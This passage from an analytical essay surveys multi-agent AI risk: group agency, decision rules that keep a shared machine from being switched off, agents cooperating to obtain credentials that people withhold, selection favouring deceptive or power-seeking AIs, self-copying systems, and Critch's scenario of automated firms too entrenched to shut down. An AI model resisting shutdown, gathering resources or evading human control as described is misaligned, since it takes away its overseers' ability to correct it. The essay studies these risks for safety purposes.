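In the dialogue, an outsider offers Alice and Bob two deals. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have the same number of mushrooms as before, and she could give him one of the peppers. Soares thinks clever agents who wanted peppers would find a way to do this. They might not need a side payment. If the offer is equally likely to be "Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1" or the reverse,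 both do well by agreeing in advance to accept either one.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) use this to argue that committees will tend to become utility maximisers. In their example, John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. These vetoes can leave them with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

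John and David can do better if each gives up his veto. If one kind of offer comes more often than the other, they can drop vetoes at random, with the probabilities set so that they eat anchovies as often as before. Suppose that 100 pizzas would otherwise include 30 mushroom, 40 anchovy and 30 pepperoni. A balanced contract might move ten from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, leaving 20, 40 and 40. The net effect is to replace ten mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which suits both of them. They can keep gaining from further contracts until no such gap remains, at which point their choices fit a single utility function.

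This gives the members a reason to unify, which the threat of exploitation often doesn't. But Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several ways it can fail. The parties may not agree on how to divide the gain. They may expect different offers, so there may be no pair of probabilities that looks good to both. They must also care about the future when they sign, although the simple model has them consider only the next pizza when they trade. Each must trust the other not to use a veto that the contract gave up. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a broker could earn money by arranging such contracts, so economists who think most real markets don't act like one agent should explain why nobody has done so. The costs of bargaining and enforcement seem a fairly ordinary explanation. Soares himself accepts that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed gains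 than at avoiding pumps.

The costs could be lower for AI agents if, as Bostrom suggests, they can enforce deals by letting one another inspect their goals. The nine agents could, for example, form a buyers' pool and cut their bills. But the pool would unify them only on what the contract covers, and the pricing agents would still compete with those of other firms. Testing is needed to tell whether a particular group is unified enough to count as one agent.

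### A test based on interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues propose ascribing agency to a group when we can predict its joint behaviour by treating that behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal. Unlike many philosophical accounts, theirs doesn't require members to have shared intentions or to model one another's minds.

Their models have two layers. One contains events, such as an agent's bid, the price and the bill. The other contains the mechanisms that produce these events, such as the agent's bidding policy or the market's pricing rule. The mechanisms can respond to each other, so a change in the pricing rule may lead an agent to adopt a new policy.

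An agent is a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function. In the main version of the definition, this means that for every setting of the other mechanisms, it adopts a policy that maximises expected utility in that setting. This alone would count even a stone as an agent, because anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

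To find out whether a group is an agent, they compare a detailed model, which contains all the members, with a simpler one that has a single decision-maker in the group's place. They need two translations. One, written τ, converts detailed events into simple ones, for example nine separate rentals into one total. The other, written ω, converts a change to the members' mechanisms into a change in the simple model. The simple model is a valid causal abstraction if, for every change y that ω can translate,

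P(τ(events) after change y in the detailed model) = P(events after change ω(y) in the simple model).

The condition must also hold when nobody changes anything, so if the detailed model can settle into several stable states, the simple one must have the same set of them. When the condition holds, the group is a collective agent if the single decision-maker in the simple model is an agent. In a strong abstraction, every possible change to the simple model also corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

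The simple model has to predict what happens after interventions as well as match past behaviour. Suppose a model that treats the dairy's three agents as one profit-maximiser reproduces last year's rentals. It may still fail if the price of computing doubles and the pricing agent cuts back while the purchasing agent stocks up against further rises.

Agents that share a goal may still not behave like a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If both start at 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there. A single agent in charge of both choices would always take the 2, so modeling the pair as one agent misses this stable state. The model works if each agent instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Copies of one model working on the same task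 therefore share a goal but may still fail to act as one agent, depending on how each copy reasons about the others.

### A goal that no member has

The reverse can also happen. Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, have two parts. The critic predicts the reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor aims at high ones, so neither aims at the reward itself.

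Suppose an actor can take one of two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.9, and the system gets a reward with probability 0.6 in the good state and 0.1 otherwise. An accurate critic predicts 0.20 for the first action and 0.55 for the second, so the actor takes the second. Swapping the two reward probabilities changes the critic's predictions to 0.50 and 0.15, so the actor takes the first. A single agent maximising the reward would make the same choice as the actor in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for every setting of the probabilities in their one-step model. Earlier researchers had suggested that such a system could be viewed as one agent, but hadn't argued for it.

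The result matters for predicting what the system will try to influence. A standard analysis of incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic, considered separately, has a reason to manipulate the state that the reward depends on. The pair, considered as a single agent, does have a reason to manipulate it. Checking each member for a dangerous goal could therefore miss a goal that belongs to the whole.

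The proof is limited, though, because the simple model leaves out the critic and so can't predict what happens if somebody tampers with the critic's predictions. The critic is also trained to be accurate about what the pair ends up maximising. An engineer designed the parts of an actor-critic system to fit together, and nothing comparable connects the bus operator's pricing agent with the printing works' maintenance agent.

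### Ruling out a group agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction (Proposition 16). If every member follows a fixed policy that stays the same however the surrounding mechanisms change, the group isn't a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction, provided the simple model distinguishes all the inputs on which the group's behaviour depends.

The proof uses the fact that members with fixed policies give the same joint response to the same inputs, whatever else has changed. When the group is translated into the simple model, its response to given inputs is also the same in every setting. A non-trivial agent has to change its policy in at least one setting, so the group is not a non-trivial agent.

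A fixed policy can react to events. If each of the nine agents ran a script that rented an hour whenever the price fell below $2, their rentals would change with the price. But the scripts would keep renting in the same way after the hours stopped being useful, so they couldn't make up a non-trivial agent. The condition on inputs is needed because a simple model that lumps different situations together may make fixed rules look adaptive. For example, suppose the scripts behave differently in the morning and the afternoon, but the simple model records only the day. A change in when offers arrive will then look like a change of policy.

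The proposition says that a group of fixed rules isn't a non-trivial agent. It leaves open whether a group of adaptive members is one, and most interesting AI agents adapt. The proposition is also hard to apply to a language model with frozen weights. The weights define a fixed function from text to action, yet the model may act quite differently once it reads that its circumstances have changed. Whether it counts as a fixed rule may depend on how the modeller treats that text, as an ordinary input or as part of the mechanism. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using the framework on debate, an oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other, to help rule out collusion between the debaters. They discuss language-model agents only as a future application.

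### How the voting rule changes the result

Their simulation shows how much can depend on the decision rule. It has five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, the largest with 412 and the smallest with 99. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens get some benefit from their own country's pollution, but they also suffer one harm that rises with the square of that pollution and another that rises with the square of the world total. The researchers then lowered citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

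The simple model treats each country as one agent with the same kind of utility function as a citizen. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in citizens' tastes into changes in the country's, and tested the model on 500 others. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention. The errors below are summed over the five countries and averaged over the test cases.

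| Voting rule | One-agent model's error | Baseline's error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The sum of the utility functions has the same form as each of them, so the country is provably one agent. The remaining error therefore comes from estimation and is not evidence against the country's agency. The median result is more informative, because no proof guaranteed that the one-agent model would work. It worked quite well, at least with citizens whose preferences all had the same shape and varied within narrow ranges.

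Under the random-dictator rule, each country picks a citizen by lot and acts on that citizen's preferences. The model did worse than the baseline, even though Jørgensen and colleagues helped it estimate one of its parameters. Each country still had a single goal on each occasion, that of the citizen drawn. But the goal changed from draw to draw, and a model based only on the citizens' preferences can't predict who will be drawn, so the countries lacked a stable goal that an outsider could use to predict their behavior.

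The simulation uses simple agents and is meant as a proof of concept, but the same citizens formed a predictable agent under two rules and not under the third. Knowing a group's members and their goals therefore isn't enough to tell whether it acts as one agent. This result is consistent with both Drexler's claim that systems of agents need not be single agents and the claim that some of them are.

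### Two agents and one off switch

The decision rule also affects whether a group stays in operation. A single agent with random preferences over three jobs and "off" avoids "off" with probability 3/4. Suppose instead that two agents share one machine and each independently ranks the four outcomes at random.

Under one possible rule, the machine stays on only if there is a job that both agents prefer to "off". An agent prefers any given job to "off" with probability 1/2, so both do with probability 1/4. Adding this up over the three jobs gives 3/4, but that counts some cases more than once. Both agents prefer a given pair of jobs to "off" with probability (1/3)² = 1/9, so we subtract 1/3 for the three pairs. Both prefer all three jobs to "off" with probability (1/4)² = 1/16, which we add back. The machine therefore stays on with probability 3/4 − 1/3 + 1/16 = 23/48, a little under half.

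Another rule turns the machine off only if both agents rank "off" first. Each does so with probability 1/4, so the machine turns off with probability 1/16 and stays on with probability 15/16. Under a random dictator rule, one randomly chosen agent decides alone, so the machine stays on with probability 3/4, as it would with a single agent. The same calculation works for nine agents.

| Rule | All agents have the same ranking | Two independent agents | Nine independent agents |
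|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on only for a job that every agent prefers to "off" | 75% | 47.9% | 0.6% |
| Random dictator | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Switch off only if every agent ranks "off" first | 75% | 93.75% | Over 99.999% |

The decision rule matters only when the agents' rankings differ. In that case, the same nine agents, with the same preferences, almost always shut down under one rule and almost never under another. The group's tendency to persist therefore depends on the rule, and it can be very strong even if the group is not an agent that wants to persist.

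The percentages assume that every ranking is equally likely, so Thorstad's objection to counting outcomes applies to them. The order of the two-agent figures doesn't depend on that assumption. If both agents prefer some job to "off", then neither ranks "off" first, so either agent would keep the machine on as dictator. And if at least one would keep it on as dictator, then they don't both rank "off" first. So whatever the agents' rankings, the rule that requires a unanimous vote for "off" keeps the machine on whenever either of the other two rules does.

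Many real arrangements resemble that rule, because they require agreement for a change and otherwise leave things running. Wentworth's committee is also biased towards its current state. One member with a reason to keep that state can block a shutdown if the committee is running or a restart if it is off, so the bias favours operation only when the committee is already running.

A group can keep running when all its members would rather it stopped. Suppose two agents share a machine. One ranks the outcomes A, off, B, C from best to worst, and the other ranks them B, off, A, C. Neither puts "off" first, so the machine stays on. If it does job C for as long as they disagree, both get their worst outcome, which no goal that respected their shared preferences would lead to. They therefore have a reason to make the kind of contract that Wentworth and Lorell describe, and both would accept one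 that switches the machine off. If each values its favourite job highly enough, they might instead agree to alternate between A and B, and the machine would stay on. Becoming more like a single agent could therefore end the group's operation or prolong it, depending on what the members want.

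## Do agents with different goals end up wanting the same resources?

A group's decision rule acts on its members' preferences, so if members with unrelated goals tend to want the same things, a group with no goal of its own may still consistently pursue them. If each member competently pursues its own goal, the members might work together to get resources for everyone or fight over resources that only some of them can have.

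### What a varied crowd can agree on

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a short online essay, argues that agents with different goals have a reason to collaborate on any subgoal that would help all of them. As the group grows and its goals become more varied, fewer subgoals help everyone, and those that do must be useful for many different tasks, which makes them instrumentally convergent. A larger group can also do things that a smaller one can't, so the essay predicts that large, diverse groups will collaborate on ambitious, general subgoals.

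Adding members with different goals can reduce the number of projects that everyone in a collective could share, without changing what any member wants. Two dairies' pricing agents might build a milk-price forecaster together, but once agents for a bus operator and a printing works join, cheaper computing may be the only project that still interests everyone.

Invented numbers can illustrate how strong the filter is. Suppose each agent independently has a 95% chance of benefiting from a general subgoal, such as more computing time, and a 20% chance of benefiting from a narrow one, such as a milk forecaster.

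| Agents | All find the general subgoal useful | All find the narrow subgoal useful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 4% |
| 10 | 60% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 50 | 8% | About 1 in 10³⁵ |

With a thousand narrow subgoals to choose from, two agents would share 40 on average, but ten agents would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of all sharing even one. Agents are therefore much more likely to share a general subgoal, though fifty agents would all agree on it only 8% of the time.

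There is about a 96% chance that at least 45 of the fifty agents will find the general subgoal useful, while a narrow one will appeal to about ten. The essay expects large coalitions to form around general subgoals when collaboration has "nonlinear returns", meaning roughly that a group's output grows faster than its size. Suppose a coalition's output is proportional to the square of its membership and the members split it equally. Each member of a group of 47 then gets 4.7 times as much as each member of a group of ten. If output grew only in proportion to membership, an agent would get the same amount in either group and would have no reason to prefer the larger one.

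The calculation also treats "useful" as yes or no. The printing works' maintenance agent may find a better way of communicating with the other eight agents useful and still do more for its target by inspecting a press. This is Thorstad's distinction between goal realization and goal pursuit, and it applies to every member of a coalition, since each needs a reason to pursue the shared resource as well as a use for it. Members may also prefer to let others do the work if they will benefit anyway. The calculation also assumes independence, but agents built on the same model, or working for similar firms, will probably find the same things useful more often than these figures suggest.

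The essay says at the start that one version of the idea is trivial and another is empirically false, with something useful in between. The trivial version is presumably that whatever suits everyone must be fairly general, and the false one that crowds reliably unite to pursue such things. The essay also says that the effect may reduce to ordinary instrumental convergence. In the single-agent argument, convergence grows with an agent's ambition, planning horizon and skill at choosing means, while in a crowd it is supposed to grow with the number and variety of agents. But serving many different goals at once may be much like serving one long-term goal, and a group that gets better at communicating resembles an agent that gets better at thinking.

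The most important assumption is that the agents' goals don't conflict. According to the essay, some version of the dynamic should still occur if they do, though it would be much more complicated. But goals that don't conflict can require the same scarce resources. Running buses on time doesn't conflict with printing brochures, but only one of them can use a particular machine in a given hour.

### Shared access and split money

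The essay suggests that a crowd might converge on slightly different things than a single agent would. It might care more about improving its members' ability to communicate and organise. It might also prefer resources that members can share without leaving less for each other, such as administrator credentials for a common computer system, to what economists call rival resources, such as money, which members have to split.

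Suppose the nine agents can work together either to obtain $90 or to produce a forecast that is worth $90 to each of them. Split evenly, the money gives each agent $10, while the forecast is worth $810 in total because all nine can use it. If a tenth agent joins, each share of the money falls, to as little as $9, unless the newcomer brings in at least $10 more. Sharing the forecast with the newcomer takes nothing away from the others. A coalition therefore has a reason to stay small when it seeks money, but it can welcome anybody who helps when it seeks something every member can use in full.

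Most resources can be shared in some ways but not in others. A forecast that computing will be expensive tomorrow loses much of its value once every agent has it, because they all buy today and push the price up. Credentials are easy to copy, but the machines they unlock have limited capacity, and an administrator can often revoke another's access. Agents might therefore cooperate to get into a system and compete once inside. Better communication is probably the most shareable of these resources, though competing firms' agents have information they want to keep to themselves.

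The essay leaves open how a group makes its decisions, and suggests that in an economic model the things useful to everyone would have high prices. In a looser social setting, more useful subgoals would spread more easily between agents. A high price shows that many agents want something, but not that they are cooperating to get it. When the nine agents bid up the price of computing time, each would be better off if the other eight stopped.

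A comment below *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* discusses the film *Highlander*, in which immortals fight until only one is left to rule. The commenter argues that "I alone shall rule" is a convergent goal, but one that refers to whoever has it. Two agents with this goal share it in one sense, but their goals are incompatible because each wants to be the only ruler. Most of Bostrom's convergent goals also refer to the agent that has them, such as its own survival, resources and unchanged final goals. So the members of a group can all have such a goal without the group having a common one.

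The essay also floats a "toy idea" that agents that foresee the dynamic and dislike where it leads could coordinate to prevent it. It calls this more fragile than the original effect, because other agents would have a reason to break up the resistance, and suggests that developers could make such resistance easier.

*2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), a discussion between Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and plex, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, contains a similar disagreement. Tang thinks that enough of the main players could set norms and police agents that pursue power without limit. Tang cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent because it committed governments to phasing out Freon before the replacements were commercially viable. Plex replies that no one has held back a technology as important as AI economically and strategically. Plex also thinks that defection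 comes in degrees and is much easier to conceal than to detect. Agents that compete slightly harder than they admit would then gain a little at each step unless the group could punish them. Both speakers think that restraint needs enforcement, which the nine agents lack, but they differ on how many players have to take part.

### When one player's gain is another's loss

A more formal case for competition comes from *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021), which extends Turner's POWER measure to games in which each player has a private goal and chooses a strategy. A player's POWER is the best reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, given the other players' strategies.

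They proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, the players' total POWER is at least that number. It equals that number exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. For example, suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins $1 from the second if the sides match and loses $1 if they don't. If the first player always shows heads and the second chooses at random, the second has a POWER of 1 because switching to tails would win every time. The first has a POWER of 0 because no strategy does better than break even on average. If both choose at random, neither can gain by switching, and their total POWER falls from 1 to 0.

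Better play lowers the players' total power because each player makes fewer mistakes for the others to exploit. Stavrianos and Turner suggest a general principle, "power-scarcity", by which one agent's gain in power tends to come at another's expense, increasingly so as agents become more capable. Their proof covers only constant-sum games, where the players' interests are completely opposed. They suspect that power isn't scarce when everyone has identical rewards, and they left the cases in between for later research. Those cases include markets, where agents mostly have unrelated goals.

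### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) tested one of these intermediate cases in a simulation. Two agents, H for a human and A for a powerful AI, move around a maze with 31 open cells. They act at the same time, and each can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. A state is a pair of positions, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states. In each trial, each agent gets a random reward between 0 and 1 for every state, so its reward depends on where both agents are.

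Two agents that adapt to each other can settle into several different equilibria, which would leave POWER ambiguous. Harris and Suo avoided this by having the agents learn one after the other:

1. H learns the best policy for its reward function while A moves at random. This represents people who learned to live in the world before powerful AI existed.
2. Harris and Suo freeze H's policy. A then learns the best policy for its own reward function against the frozen H, as a much faster learner might.
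3. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate how well each agent does, on average, from every state.

The two measures have the same form as the single-agent one:

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_A(s | π_H, π_A) − R_A(s)]

V_H(s | π_H, π_A) is the discounted reward that H collects from state s when the agents follow the policies π_H and π_A, and V_A is the same for A. E is the average over pairs of reward functions. Unlike in the single-agent case, π_H is no longer optimal, because H learned it before A became capable.

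Harris and Suo then compared two correlations. The correlation between the agents' rewards measures how well their final goals agree, and the correlation between their POWERs across all states measures how well their instrumental goals agree. Both correlations are 1 if the agents always have the same rewards. In the maze, Harris and Suo made the rewards independent, so the first correlation was 0. If unrelated final goals led to unrelated instrumental goals, the second would also be 0.

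It was negative every time. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". They repeated the experiment with a short planning horizon (γ = 0.1) and a long one (γ = 0.99), and with a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, so each can block the other.

| Planning horizon | Agents can overlap | Agents can't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

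The negative correlation also appeared outside the maze, at about −0.5 on an open 3 × 3 grid where the agents could overlap. Harris and Suo varied the correlation between the agents' rewards by making the rewards identical in some trials and independent in the rest. The correlation between POWERs rose to zero only when the correlation between rewards reached about 0.2, though this threshold depends on how they mixed the two kinds of trial.

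Blocking had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lost options when they were next to each other, so both did better apart, and this common interest made the correlation less negative. In one pair of positions, H's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 when Harris and Suo introduced the blocking rule, because A now stood in its way. When A was far-sighted, it could use the rule against H, and A's POWER was highest when it was close enough to trap H in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

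The results don't show that planning further ahead makes agents more competitive in general. Harris found that, for a single agent, a longer horizon concentrates POWER in a few central positions, which suggested that far-sighted agents would compete for them. But when the agents could overlap, the far-sighted pair had a weaker negative correlation (−0.32) than the other pair (−0.54). When the agents blocked each other, the two pairs had about the same correlation.

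### How much of this is competition?

A negative correlation can arise on this measure without the agents competing for resources. Suppose H can choose between two cells while A can't move. H picks the better of two random rewards, which is worth 2/3 on average, and A gets 1/2. Now suppose A can also choose between two cells. Each of H's moves could then end in either of two states. Because H learned while A moved at random, it can only compare the average reward of each move's two possible states. H's expected reward falls to 37/60, or about 0.62, while A's rises to 2/3. H would do just as badly if A kept moving at random, because its loss comes from not knowing where A will go.

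The calculation covers only the next step, but with γ = 0.1 the next step has 90% of the weight. The figures for short-sighted agents may therefore reflect unpredictable neighbours more than rivalry. The blocked corridor is better evidence of competition, since A does best from the positions that let it trap H. Even there, the measure shows the value of being able to block, not of actually blocking. Harris told a reader that A would rather keep its own options open than stand at the mouth of the corridor, though it values having the choice.

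The simulation also leaves out what the crowds essay relies on. The agents can't communicate, trade or make agreements, and they have no joint project that would produce more than they could separately. There are only two agents, one of which always responds last, so the simulation is a poor model of nine roughly matched agents that keep adjusting to each other. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as existence proofs and anecdotal examples, chosen from hundreds of experiments, and note that real rewards are sparser and less even than theirs. In early tests, the way A moved while H was learning affected the results fairly strongly.

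There seems to have been little direct follow-up, although Harris and Suo released their software so that others could test such claims. A note now at the top of Stavrianos and Turner's post warns against treating a reward function as a specification of an agent's goal, since rewards during training shape a system and don't necessarily become what it wants. This matters a great deal for extending the finding to trained language models, but less inside the maze, where the agents compute the best policy for their rewards exactly.

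### How much they take, and who holds it

Agents that all want the same resource don't necessarily take more of it as a group, because the total depends on supply as well as demand. If the market for computing has only 900 hours to sell, nine agents that all want more will pay a higher price for the same 900 hours. If suppliers respond to the higher price by adding machines, the total can rise to 1,800.

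Competition can also use up resources without any member gaining them. In a standard economic model of a contest, each competitor chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With n equal competitors and a prize worth V, the total spent in equilibrium is V × (n − 1)/n. Nine agents competing for a $900 prize would spend $800 in total, and each would expect to gain about $11. If they could trust each other to split the prize equally, each would get $100. Some of what looks like resource acquisition may therefore be spending on rivalry, which cooperation would reduce.

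Cooperation has the opposite effect when outsiders hold the resource and the members can get it only by acting together. Nine agents that pool what they know might obtain credentials that none could obtain alone. Their cooperation then raises the total and harms whoever was keeping them out. The crowds argument is more worrying here than in a contest over computing time, particularly if the outsiders are people trying to keep control of a system.

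We also learn little from a total about who can use it. Suppose the 1,800 hours in December consist of 600 for the dairy's agents, 500 for the bus operator's and 700 for the printing works'. While the agents act separately, nobody can direct all 1,800 hours at one purpose, so the larger total gives them no joint power. A coalition with a common budget could direct its members' hours within the limits of its agreement, and an agent that won most of the hours could use them as it liked.

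Agents that cooperate on a shared goal don't necessarily end up with equal power either. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis warn that when developers train a team of agents only to maximise the reward for a common task, power can become so concentrated that one agent's failure or hostility would ruin the result for the whole team. They argue that training should explicitly discourage this concentration.

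## Can resources accumulate when nothing in the system aims at them?

A group's use of a resource can grow even if no member wants more of it. Suppose a supplier sells two versions of the dairy's pricing agent that are identical except that, by an accident of design, one rents an hour of computing for each price it sets and the other rents two. Neither has a target that involves computing. The two-hour version happens to set slightly better prices, so managers who compare profits keep it and cancel the other. The supplier then builds its next products from that version. If this goes on, most pricing agents on the market will use a lot of computing, and an observer who saw only the rental receipts might conclude that they seek it.

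Biologists call this selection. The make-up of a population changes because some members last longer or multiply faster than others. People copy, fund and keep the systems that did well, so whatever those systems have in common spreads with them, even if no planner foresaw that a resource would help and went after it. The managers in the example aim at profit and the supplier aims at sales, but nobody aims at the extra hours.

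### From 1% to half

The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary theory, gives the speed of this process. Let x be one type's share of the population, f the factor by which that type grows in a cycle, and f̄ the average growth factor of the whole population. Then

x (next cycle) = x × f / f̄

A type that grows faster than average gains share, and a type that grows more slowly loses it, even if its own numbers are rising.

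Suppose systems of one type hold 1% of all computing power and grow 5% faster per cycle than the rest. The ratio of their holdings to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.05 each cycle, so they hold half of all computing power when 1.05ⁿ = 99, after about 94 cycles. The change is hard to notice at first, since the type still holds only about 10% after 50 cycles, but it holds 99% after 188. With an advantage of 1% instead of 5%, it would need about 462 cycles to reach half. The 94 cycles take 94 years if firms replace their agents once a year, but less than two years if they replace them every week.

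The equation tracks each type's share of computing, not the total. The total can't rise if the number of machines is fixed, but if supply can expand, selection makes the total grow faster. Suppose the other systems' computing grows by 2% per cycle and the faster type's by 7.1%, so the faster type's growth factor is 5% larger. The total grows by about 2.05% per cycle at first, when the faster type holds about 1% of it, and by 4.55% once the two types hold equal amounts, although no system has changed its behaviour.

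These figures assume that the advantage lasts, but the fast growers might bid up the price of computing until the extra hours no longer paid for themselves. In the equation, selection increases the use of a resource only when systems that use more of it are more likely to be copied, funded or kept. If the dairy's managers judged pricing agents on running costs alone, the one-hour version would spread and the total would fall.

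### Do AI products meet the conditions for selection?

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ from one another, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the differences. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss whether AI systems meet these conditions, and much of their discussion applies to products that people buy.

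| Condition | AI products that people buy | Difference from wild organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Suppliers sell different models with different instructions and tools | Engineers make large changes on purpose, and copying errors hardly matter |
| Copying | Suppliers build new versions from old ones and run exact copies | Suppliers also take ideas from their rivals |
| Differential survival | Buyers renew some products and cancel others | People decide what counts as success |

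Boudry and Friederich think that copying between rivals weakens the case for treating AI development as natural selection, because it mixes the lines of descent. That seems right for predicting which product will win. But copying probably helps a habit such as renting extra hours spread faster, since suppliers can adopt it from rivals instead of being replaced by them.

AI products meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, but the conditions are weak. A kennel meets them too, because dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Meeting the conditions means that some traits will spread, but which ones depends on how selection is done.

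### Breeders and wild populations

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks drew a much stronger conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others are likely to return the favour, and he doubts that these will hold between people and far more capable AI systems. He expects pressure to beat rivals to lead companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective agents available. These agents, he thinks, will be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. They could also change much faster than living things, because software is quick to copy.

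Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's minimal definition and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses. In the wild, an instinct for self-preservation nearly always helps an animal leave descendants. Under domestication, breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to release, and will presumably try to weed out those that seem selfish or deceitful. Boudry and Friederich don't claim domesticated systems are safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

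The two sides mean different things by "selfish", however. Boudry and Friederich call an AI system selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense as selfish. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. Such an AI reduces human control whatever its goals are. The domestication argument is strong against the claim that markets will give AI systems a survival instinct. It is much weaker against the claim that markets will spread systems whose use happens to reduce people's control, because buyers may not notice or may not mind.

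Breeding can also produce traits that breeders never wanted. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make the related point that as AI systems become more complex, evaluators can judge them only by their behaviour, so rare catastrophic failures are hard to find. If a system fails badly on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault.

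In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In the ecosystem case, systems that copied themselves without permission would compete for computing time and money, and those best at getting them would leave the most copies. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be very dangerous. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, evolving AI could also pass on traits it acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. Boudry and Friederich see design as a reason to expect less blind selection, because intelligent systems could steer their own development. Both views may be right, because design makes change faster and makes its direction depend on the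 designer's goals.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that the ecosystem scenario is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller and colleagues answer that some systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they accept that evolution did not cause this. Elsewhere, Boudry points out that computer viruses have been spreading and mutating since the 1980s without taking over the internet. This is weak evidence about a population that could adapt, because his joint paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as things that multiply without any source of variation. The virus example does show that defenders can hold off self-copying software as long as it doesn't improve much by itself.

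Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but want measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need stricter control. Without them, it is hard to classify a market like that of the nine agents. People control every purchase in it, so it counts as breeding, but no single breeder sees all the agents. The dairy, the bus operator and the printing works each choose agents by their own results, and none of them chooses how much computing the whole market uses. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce outcomes nobody intended, though they don't think it will produce selfish AI by default.

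### Critch's automated companies

In 2021, AI researcher Andrew Critch built a theory of catastrophe around such outcomes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to play out no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group not to go may even be easier than persuading one member.

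In his main story, competing companies sell software that advises managers, and it works so well that it replaces many of them. Firms that don't automate fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell goods so cheaply that courts, which judge monopolies by harm to consumers, find no case against them. They settle their accounts in digital currencies that regulators can't follow. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives don't fit human survival, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

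Critch then varies the details of the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of being left behind, and governments demand more reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules and the stricter countries relax theirs. In a fast version, software organisations that trade in a digital currency start covering the Earth with factories in their second year. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production, whoever supplies it. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that brings a process back on course after a disturbance. He advises against treating the process as an agent, and adds that some robust processes are good, such as the routines that keep highly reliable organisations safe.

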